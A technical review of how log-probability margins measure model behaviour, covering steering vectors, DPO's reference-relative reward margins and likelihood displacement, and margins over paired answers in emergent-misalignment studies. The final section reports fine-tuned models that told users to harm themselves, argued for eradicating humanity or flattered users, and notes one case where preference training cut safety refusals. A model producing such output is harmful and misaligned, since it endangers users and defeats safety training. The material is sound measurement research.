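The following invented shifts show which statistics reveal the problem. Each set has nine questions.

| | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Margin shifts (nats) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | −2.5, −1.5, −1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0 |
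| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Lowest shift | 0.8 | −2.5 |
| Share reversed | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The sets have the same mean, and the mixed one looks better by its median. Their standard deviations differ, but that does not prove that any question reversed. Eight shifts of 0.3 nats and one of 6.6 also have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.1, but all are positive.

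Reporting the share of negative shifts answers the question directly. But like the positive fraction, this share doesn't reflect the size of the shifts, so researchers need to report it with the lowest values or a histogram. They could also set a bound for trivial shifts, as Fitch did for position effects, and count only reversals larger than that bound.

Testing more questions makes the mean more precise but still hides how much the effect varies between questions. With 500 questions and the same spread as the mixed set, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 nats, even though the margins on a third of the questions had moved the wrong way.

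Which vector is more useful depends on the starting margins. If every question starts at −1.25 nats, the uniform shifts change no answers, because the largest is only 1.2 nats, while the mixed shifts change six to the answer that shows the trait. If every question starts at +0.75 nats, the uniform shifts again change no answers, but the mixed shifts change three to the answer that doesn't show the trait.

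### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predicted both larger mean shifts and fewer reversals. One is how closely the activation differences for individual questions align with the steering vector. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged into the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long.

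The other property is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. The discriminability index, d′, is the distance between the two group means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If the means are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and many activations from one group lie among those of the other. When the groups overlap this much, adding the same vector to every activation is a crude way to turn one kind of answer into the other.

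Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended these findings to newer models in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, testing six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. In simulated activations, where they knew the true direction of the trait, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered that direction.

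Their outcome was the slope of the average curve, so a high ratio predicts a strong average effect but doesn't guarantee that few questions reverse. The evidence is also correlational, as they acknowledge.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied single-word completions instead of traits. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the activations at each layer, and measured how often the correct token ranked first. Across 24 concepts and five models, this accuracy at the best layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a target token, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for whether numbers are odd or even.

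A model can also hold information in a form that steering with a simple vector does not affect. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network recovered most of the correct answers in five groups of factual and word tasks, but the logit lens recovered none. Steering had no effect at that layer and worked only in later ones.

These predictors may not carry over to written replies, since their successful predictions all concern answer letters or single words. Across 50 traits, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered text showed the trait (r = −0.045). They used the raw size of the separation, whereas d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio also account for the spread, so their result does not directly conflict with the successful predictions.

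### Does a reversed margin mean reversed behaviour?

Tan and colleagues give two reasons for treating the answer letters as a sign of behaviour. In their prompts, "A" and "B" consistently had the two highest logits, so the model was about to answer the question. Earlier work had found that once a reply begins with a letter, the rest usually agrees with that option. When the margin on such a question decreases, the model becomes less likely to choose the answer that shows the trait, even if the decrease is too small to change which answer is more probable.

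A steering vector can lower the margin for the short-sighted answer on some questions without pushing the model away from short-sightedness, because it may also affect the answer letters. Suppose it adds 1 nat to the short-sighted answer, whichever letter it has, and 2 nats to "B" over "A". The margin then shifts by +3 nats when the short-sighted answer is B and by −1 when it is A. If the labels are evenly split, the shift is negative on half the questions, although the vector favours short-sightedness on all of them. Asking each question with both label orders and averaging the two shifts would recover the 1 nat.

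Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had randomised the letters when building their vectors. Some datasets were easier to steer when "A" showed the trait and others when "B" did, and "Yes" was generally easier than "No". These differences explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction for answer bias can't remove the effect, because it subtracts the same constant from the margin before and after steering, which leaves the shift unchanged.

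In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels in four models. They asked the models whether an action in a given setting was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They built vectors with these labels, then tested the same vectors with the letters assigned in each of the five other ways.

With the original labels, steering raised the average margin for the intended answer by 4.63 nats. After relabelling, the margin between the original letters still rose by 3.00 to 4.13 nats, but the change in the margin between the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to +2.18 nats. In two of the five relabellings, the average shift was away from the intended meaning. If the researchers had tested only the original labels, they could not have separated steering's effect on the letters from its effect on the meanings.

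This was a demanding test, because the letters had fixed meanings when Gao and colleagues built the vectors. The result also varied. On a set of everyday moral judgements, the shifts followed meaning more than letters. On some tests, the shifts in Qwen2.5 7B followed meaning more than those in the other models did.

Steering can also affect written replies differently from margins. Gao and colleagues applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 models and had three language models judge the replies. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, lowered the average margin by 0.48 nats but raised the judged sycophancy of the replies. The refusal vector greatly raised the margin but did not clearly change written refusals. The judges' scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 180 replies. However, the letter tests and the written tests used different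 steering strengths.

Raj also compared the two kinds of test. GPT-5.6 Sol rated replies from four models from 0 to 4, without knowing which replies came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, and hallucination scores rose whichever way Raj steered. Judge errors may partly explain these results. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by rating nonsense as hallucination.

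These comparisons use averages, so they don't show what happens on the individual questions that reverse. To find out, researchers would need to measure the margin with both labellings and collect written replies to the same questions at the same steering strength.

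## Preference training: margins measured against a reference model

Preference training changes a model's parameters, whereas steering changes its activations while it runs. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model has marked one response in each pair as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), includes a margin in its training objective but measures it relative to a second model. Training can therefore appear successful while the trained model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

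### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before preference training. If r is the reward, the best model under this penalty is

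P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × [log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x).

DPO skips the separate reward model and treats the language model's own log-probabilities as if they defined a reward in this way. It also assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. Both responses have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward margin,

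reward margin = β × (m − m_ref),

where m is the trained model's summed margin for the chosen response over the rejected one and m_ref is the reference model's. The loss for one pair is log(1 + exp(−reward margin)), which falls as the reward margin rises.

Suppose the reference model gives a pair a margin of −30 nats and the trained model gives it −10. If β is 0.1, the reward margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 30) = +2. The loss is 0.13, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models were identical and the reward margin was zero. A reward margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that a rater would prefer the chosen response. But the trained model's margin is still −10 nats, so it gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

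The accuracy that training software displays can hide this. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a pair as correct if the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so it would count the pair above as correct. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) examined training pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found that almost half of those a DPO model's rewards ranked correctly had a negative per-token margin.

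Reward margins also depend on β. A reward margin of 2 represents a margin shift of 20 nats if β is 0.1 and 40 nats if β is 0.05, so reward margins from runs with different values of β are not directly comparable.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured the model's own margins instead. It defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, which is the same as the positive fraction except for ties. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

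They also calculated the accuracy that each model would have reached if training had achieved its objective perfectly. The table gives their results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

| Model | Per-token accuracy | Ideal | Summed accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
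| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

These models are several generations old. Their accuracies with summed log-probabilities are below one half, probably in part because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability.

The ideal figures come from a formula for the margin after perfect training. If a fraction α of raters prefer the chosen response, that margin is

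m_ideal = m_ref + (1/β) × log[α/(1 − α)].

If the reference margin is −30 nats, β is 0.1 and 90% of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is −30 + 22 = −8 nats. Even perfect training would leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the raters' preference.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a model ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at or below log(1 + exp(β × m_ref)). The next table applies both results with β = 0.1. The loss always starts at 0.69.

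| Reference margin (nats) | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct | Share of raters needed for a correct ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.64 | 52.5% |
| −10 | 0.31 | 73.1% |
| −30 | 0.049 | 95.3% |
| −60 | 0.0025 | 99.8% |

Large negative margins are easy to get with long responses, because small differences per token add up.

To see how often training corrects a wrong ranking, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and followed 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially ranked wrong. Training mostly increased the reward margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

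### Why training stops short

DPO updates the model's parameters to raise each pair's margin, and the strength of the update is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(reward margin)). As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, every pair starts with a reward margin of zero and therefore a weight of one half. A pair with a reference margin of −30 nats thus starts with the same weight as a pair with a margin of +30. In the example, the weight has dropped to 0.12 by the time the model's margin has risen from −30 to −10, two thirds of the way to zero.

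Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction" and replace any negative reference margin with zero. In the example, the reward margin then becomes 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1 and the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73, so the model keeps learning from the pair. Their method had an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on tests of instruction following. A better reference model does not remove the problem, since about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had negative reference margins even when the reference was a Llama 3 8B model already trained on preferences.

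Theorists disagree about whether such pairs reveal a flaw in DPO's derivation. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the ideal RLHF model favours the chosen response in every pair. Otherwise, they say, DPO optimises for improvement over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences. But Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same ideal margin for both methods, whether it is positive or negative. On that account, a negative ideal margin results from the penalty that the two methods share. Either way, the loss can fall steadily while the model's own margin stays below zero.

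DPO can also rank responses wrongly because some pairs are compared more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, and raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the second response, which is the best, the highest probability, 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other two pairs, it gave the second response the lowest probability, 0.21.

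### Does ranking accuracy predict better replies?

Developers usually judge preference training by win rate, the share of prompts on which a person or another language model prefers the model's reply to a competitor's. Chen and colleagues compared win rate with ranking accuracy while training Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 replies. Both rose early in training, while the model's parameters were still close to those of the reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

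Meng and colleagues found a similar divergence with SimPO, a method that drops the reference model and trains directly for a per-token margin above a chosen target. As they raised the target, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly by per-token margin, but its win rate rose and then fell. At a well-chosen target, SimPO did better than DPO. With Mistral 7B, its length-adjusted win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO.

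Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a theoretical reason for the divergence. They require an evaluation to score a response higher the more likely raters are to prefer it, and to weight responses by how often the model writes them. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that applies an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements. Ranking accuracy fails the second because it counts every pair in the dataset equally, including pairs whose responses the model would almost never write.

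DPO's loss has the same weakness. If training improves the order of two responses in the dataset but moves probability to a worse response outside it, the loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate instead of loss to choose which saved version of a model to keep. In their experiments, however, methods that optimised win rate directly often did worse than the theory predicted, because they were hard to train.

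Their proof is about judging a model's quality from preference data alone. Ranking accuracy can still show what training did to particular pairs, which is how Chen and colleagues used it. They explicitly do not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

### How a margin can grow while both responses become less likely

A margin is a difference, so it rises if the rejected response loses more log-probability than the chosen one. In the example, suppose the reference model gave the chosen response −100 nats and the rejected one −70. After training, these might be −110 and −100. The margin would rise from −30 to −10 and the loss would drop to 0.13, but the chosen response would be about 22,000 times less probable than before.

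Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell sharply on test pairs as well as training pairs.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why the two probabilities tend to move together. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving how much a tiny increase in each parameter would raise that log-probability. Write g₊ for the chosen response's gradient and g₋ for the rejected one's. A small DPO step changes the parameters in proportion to g₊ − g₋, so the log-probabilities change approximately by

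chosen: C × (|g₊|² − g₊·g₋)

rejected: C × (g₊·g₋ − |g₋|²),

where C is a positive number and the product g₊·g₋ is large when the same parameter changes raise both responses. Suppose |g₊|² is 4, |g₋|² is 9 and the product is 5. The chosen response changes by −1 × C and the rejected one by −4 × C, so both fall while the margin grows by 3 × C. If the two squared lengths swap places, the changes are +4 × C and +1 × C, and the rejected response becomes more likely. The product tends to be larger when the responses share more tokens, so the closely matched pairs that work well for measuring grammar can cause trouble in training.

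The lost probability moves to other responses. To find out which ones, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, taken before training and at the largest drop.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
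|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and spellings with a leading space |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, so adding up the spellings would show a much smaller change. The first three rows are more serious because some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trace this shift to the vectors that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The update follows the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens. Subtracting "Never" from "No" can remove much of the negative meaning they share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

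The effect also occurred with full responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop. This worked better than the common alternative of adding a loss term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response.

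In longer responses, the probability may concentrate on whatever the model was already most likely to write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and reports that preferred responses and responses outside the dataset both lost probability to the model's most likely output.

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in theory, a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict. Researchers can't tell a harmless fall from a harmful one by the margin's growth, so they should report the two log-probabilities as well as the margin, and read some of the replies the model now writes.

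### Comparing margins between models

The simplest comparison uses a model before and after training, on identical pairs. The margin shift for responses a and b is

[log P_after(a) − log P_before(a)] − [log P_after(b) − log P_before(b)].

Anything that affects a response's log-probability equally in both models cancels. If response a names an obscure town that lowers its log-probability by 12 nats in each model, the town has no effect on the shift. DPO's reward margin is this shift multiplied by β. The next section uses margin shifts to study harmful fine-tuning.

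Properties that the training affects do not cancel. Suppose training makes every token 0.02 nats more probable, whatever the response is about. A response that is 100 tokens longer than the one it is compared with then gains 2 nats more.

Comparing models is harder when they use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models both assign a total log-probability of −24 nats to response a and −30 nats to response b, so each has a summed margin of +6. If one model's tokeniser splits each response into 12 tokens, its per-token margin is +0.5. If the other model's tokeniser splits a into 20 tokens and b into 30, the averages are −1.2 and −1.0, and the per-token margin is −0.2. The per-token margins have opposite signs even though the models assign the same probability to each response.

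Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem, because those counts are the same for every model. Summed margins avoid it too, as long as the candidates contain the same text. A word may be one token in one model and several in another, so the researcher must score the whole word in both.

Models also differ in sharpness, meaning how strongly they concentrate probability on their top choices. Doubling all of a model's logits, which is equivalent to halving its temperature, doubles every single-token margin but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. In the table, which uses invented margins, model B is model A with doubled logits, and model C is a different model.

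| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins on four prompts (nats) | −2, +1, +2, +3 | −4, +2, +4, +6 | +0.5, +1, +1, +1.5 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Positive fraction | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.4 |

Model B has the largest mean, but under greedy decoding it gives the same answers as A. Model C has the same mean as A and ranks every pair correctly. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation removes the effect of doubling, but the result depends on how varied the prompts are. If users sample from the models, sharpness matters because B will pick the less likely token less often than A.

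With longer responses, doubling the logits can even change the ranking. Suppose the first tokens of a and b each have a probability of 0.5. The second token of a has a probability of 0.5, with one alternative at 0.5, while the second token of b has 0.45, with 55 alternatives at 0.01 each. Response a is therefore more probable. After doubling, the second token of a stays at 0.5, but the second token of b rises to 0.97 because its many unlikely alternatives lose almost all their probability, and this makes response b more probable than a.

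The training method can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3 4B trained on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, produced confidence that matched accuracy well. DPO and reinforcement learning made the match worse. The same margin may therefore be weaker evidence of a correct answer in one version than in another.

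Li tested Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokeniser, and found two that ranked pairs correctly about equally often but had different mean margins. A difference in sharpness alone could produce that pattern, so researchers should report ranking accuracy and margin size separately.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning raised the fraction of pairs with a positive margin from 72.6% to 77.1% and the mean margin from 0.20 to 0.35 nats. Multiplying every margin by the same factor would have left the fraction unchanged, so tuning must have reversed the order of some pairs. We can't tell from these figures how much of the 75% rise in the mean came from these reversals and how much from greater sharpness.

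Both measures also depend on which pairs are tested. Li found that agreement with the reference labels was high for code but lower for refusals, safety and pairs designed to mislead. Two models that would score the same on every type of pair could therefore have different averages if they were tested on different mixtures.

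## Emergent misalignment: margins over whole responses

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model also began telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Most of this broader misbehaviour disappeared when the users in the training examples said the code was for a security course.

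Researchers usually measure the effect by having the fine-tuned model write answers and a judge rate each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or more for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Two studies from 2026 also scored fixed pairs of complete answers, one harmful and one harmless, and tracked the margin between them. Fine-tuning changed these margins greatly, but the size of the change poorly predicted how often the model gave misaligned answers.

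### Pairs of complete answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each test question, Nadaf sampled 32 answers from each fine-tuned version and had a judge rate all 96. Each pair combined a misaligned answer that scored below 30 for alignment with an aligned answer that scored at least 50. Both had to be coherent, and their lengths could differ by at most 96 tokens. Nadaf kept the eligible pair with the largest gap in alignment scores, though some questions supplied more than one pair, for a total of 195 pairs from 75 questions.

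The measure is the mean summed margin, which Nadaf splits into two halves. If a⁺ is the misaligned answer to question q and a⁻ the aligned one,

M⁺ = mean of log P(a⁺ | q), M⁻ = mean of log P(a⁻ | q), and M = M⁺ − M⁻.

M⁺ covers the misaligned answers and M⁻ the aligned ones. The full margin M rises if misaligned answers gain more log-probability than aligned ones, even if both gain.

Before any fine-tuning, the mean margin was −79.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 97.8 and a range from −328 to +133. The original model therefore gave a few of the misaligned answers a far higher probability than their aligned partners. Yet when it wrote 400 answers to the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, the judge found none misaligned.

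The answers in a pair are only loosely matched in length, so part of the mean margin of −79.4 nats may reflect length. If tokens average −0.8 nats each, a difference of 96 tokens changes the total log-probability by about 77 nats, nearly as much as the mean margin. Nadaf first tried tighter limits on the difference, of 16 and 32 tokens, but clearly misaligned answers tend to be long, and those limits excluded the worst of them.

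Length can also mislead researchers who rate written answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment within 40 examples and to keep the second round of risky advice from bringing it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

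### Why not just use the judge?

One of Nadaf's three reasons for relying mainly on margins is that the judge's scores were coarse. Across 2,100 answers from models fine-tuned in the same way, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. Only scores below 30 count as misaligned, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave a 20 instead of a 30.

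Domingues and colleagues get finer scores by averaging all the numbers the judge might write, weighted by their probabilities. As a check on candidate mass, they discard an answer if valid scores and refusals together receive less than 25% of the judge's probability. Nadaf could not use this averaging because the judge in that study, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes numbers one digit at a time. A coherence score of 85 would have become 8, and every answer would have failed the coherence test.

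The other two reasons are that the ratings did not separate models trained on insecure code from those trained on the educational version, and that a margin has a gradient, unlike a count of answers below a threshold. The same experiment tested both reasons, and a later part of this report discusses them.

Ratings can also mislead when an intervention damages the model's writing, because the share of misaligned answers can fall without the model recovering. Nadaf steered the original model towards a reckless persona, and the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4%. At the next strength it dropped to 5.4%, but only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. The topic of an answer matters too, because bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice is not emergent. Excluding answers close to the training topic lowered one model's misalignment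 rate from 33.7% to 22.6%.

The ratings were good enough to detect large effects. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero across 2,100 answers. Removing random directions instead gave a rate of 27.5%.

Rao and colleagues complain that alignment research lacks a continuous, calibrated measure, and Nadaf offers the margin as an answer. The margin is continuous but not calibrated, because no particular number of nats corresponds to a given amount of misbehaviour. It also depends on the judge, because the judge chose the candidate answers. Nadaf acknowledges that the margin covers only the kinds of misalignment that this judge recognised and these fine-tuned models produced.

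### Both halves rise, even after benign training

One of Nadaf's experiments gave different results for the misaligned half and the full margin. The experiment tested whether bad training data do more harm when they cover several subjects. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on about 230,000 tokens of bad examples, split evenly between code, medicine, finance and sports.

The sum of the effects of four separate fine-tunes, each on a quarter of the data, is a poor baseline because the misaligned half levels off after very little training. Each of these small runs raised it by 109 to 123 nats, for a sum of 472, while no model in the experiment exceeded 128. Nadaf therefore added together the parameter changes from the four runs and tested this mechanical merge without further training. Nadaf also trained a model on a benign mixture of the same size, made up of secure code, good medical advice and two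 sets of technical questions and answers.

The table gives the change from the original model, averaged over the 52 questions that did not touch on the training subjects.

| Model | Misaligned half (nats) | Aligned half (nats) | Full margin (nats) | Judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad subjects, trained together | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.4 | 26.9% |
| Four bad subjects, merged | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 | – |
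| Four benign subjects, trained together | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 | 1.0% |

Training on the four bad subjects together scored 12.6 nats higher than the merge on the misaligned half of the margin (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0), but 9.2 nats lower on the full margin (5.4 to 12.9). The full margin was lower because it subtracts the aligned half, which joint training raised by 21.8 nats more than merging did (12.6 − 21.8 = −9.2).

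Both figures are correct. The misaligned half measures whether harmful answers became more probable, and the full margin measures whether they became more probable relative to harmless ones. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the main measure before running the experiment and concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects makes misalignment worse, but that conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The ratings are inconclusive, because the rate of 26.9% was not reliably higher than the single-subject average of 15.4%, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%.

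The benign model is the more important comparison because, without it, a researcher could have taken the misaligned half's entire 128.2-nat rise from bad training as evidence of misalignment. Harmless training raised that half by 115.2 nats, 90% as much, although the judge rated only 1.0% of the benign model's answers as misaligned. Subtracting the benign model's shift leaves 13.0 nats on the misaligned half and 6.3 on the full margin, so here the two measures at least agree on the direction.

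Nadaf did not find out why the aligned half rises. One possibility is that fine-tuned models wrote both answers in every pair, so further fine-tuning on similar advice makes the style of both more probable. This would also raise the full margin if the misaligned answers are longer. Suppose they average 230 tokens and the aligned ones 154, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.5 nats. The misaligned half then rises by 115 nats, the aligned half by 77 and the full margin by 38, which almost exactly matches the benign model's results without any change in the model's attitude to harm.

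The full margin may be a worse guide to misaligned behaviour than its misaligned half. Training on bad medical advice alone raised the full margin by 36.5 to 38.6 nats, depending on the amount of data, about as much as the benign mixture did. Training on insecure code alone raised it by 39.6 to 45.8 nats. But the judge rated 14.9% of answers as misaligned after medical training and only 1.8% after code training. The misaligned half ranked the two correctly, at 118 to 122 nats for medicine and 106 to 112 for code. The rates have wide intervals, so this evidence is limited, but it is a good reason to report both halves.

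The benign result also weakens an earlier argument based on a single answer. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, scored a harmful reply containing the words "I wish I could kill humans" under three versions of a Qwen coding model. The base model and the version fine-tuned on insecure code assigned the reply similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned version assigned it a much lower one. Giordani took this as a sign that insecure code erodes earlier safety training. The comparison had no aligned reply and no model fine-tuned on harmless data, so fine-tuning in general could have caused part of the increase over the instruction-tuned version.

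Judged misalignment rates also need benign controls. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports that a judge rated some answers as misaligned even when models were fine-tuned on harmless preference data. The rate was 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) after training on aesthetic preferences and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Domingues and colleagues use a closer control, a benign model trained on the same prompts as the misaligned one but with good answers. They found almost no increase in misalignment across twelve such controls. Nadaf's benign mixture matched the bad one in size and number of subjects, but only its code and medical data had direct counterparts in the bad mixture.

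### Gradients of a margin

A small change u to a model's parameters changes a margin by approximately g·u, where g is the margin's gradient with respect to those parameters. Before training on a dataset, researchers can therefore estimate whether it will raise or lower the margin.

Nadaf compared insecure code with its educational version, which has identical answers and differs only in the requests. The first update of Adam, a common training algorithm, moves every parameter up or down by about the same amount. Nadaf calculated this update for each dataset and compared it with the gradient of the margin. On 69% of the 75 questions, the insecure version pushed the margin towards misaligned answers more strongly than the educational version did. The average difference was small, about 7% of the push that the two datasets shared, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

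The shared push is mostly unrelated to harmful content. The table shows how closely the first update on each of several datasets aligned with the gradient of the margin.

| First update from training on | Cosine similarity to the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code with educational requests | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
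| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The values are small because the model has many parameters, but those for the real datasets are all thousands of times larger than the value for the random direction. Harmless chat pushed the margin towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did. Only the difference between the two matched versions of the code can be attributed to the requests.

After full training, the margin had risen by 39.5 nats with insecure code and 35.0 nats with educational code. However, the judge rated more answers as misaligned in the models trained on educational code (4.5% to 8.0%) than in those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), based on 400 answers from each saved model. Nadaf suggests that the margin picks up a tendency that doesn't yet appear in the model's behaviour. The margin may instead respond to some other effect of the requests. The ratings are too noisy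 to rule out Nadaf's explanation, but they don't support it.

Giordani had also subtracted the average gradient and then compared gradients from the two versions of the code, finding that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. But subtracting the average removes much of what the datasets have in common and can make slightly different gradients appear to point in opposite directions. In Nadaf's data, the effects of the two versions on the margin had a correlation of 0.99 across questions.

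Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that such gradients can be useful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they used the gradients to find the training examples that contribute most to misalignment. They had a misaligned model write ten answers to each of 44 questions, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. They then weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's score minus the average score for that question.

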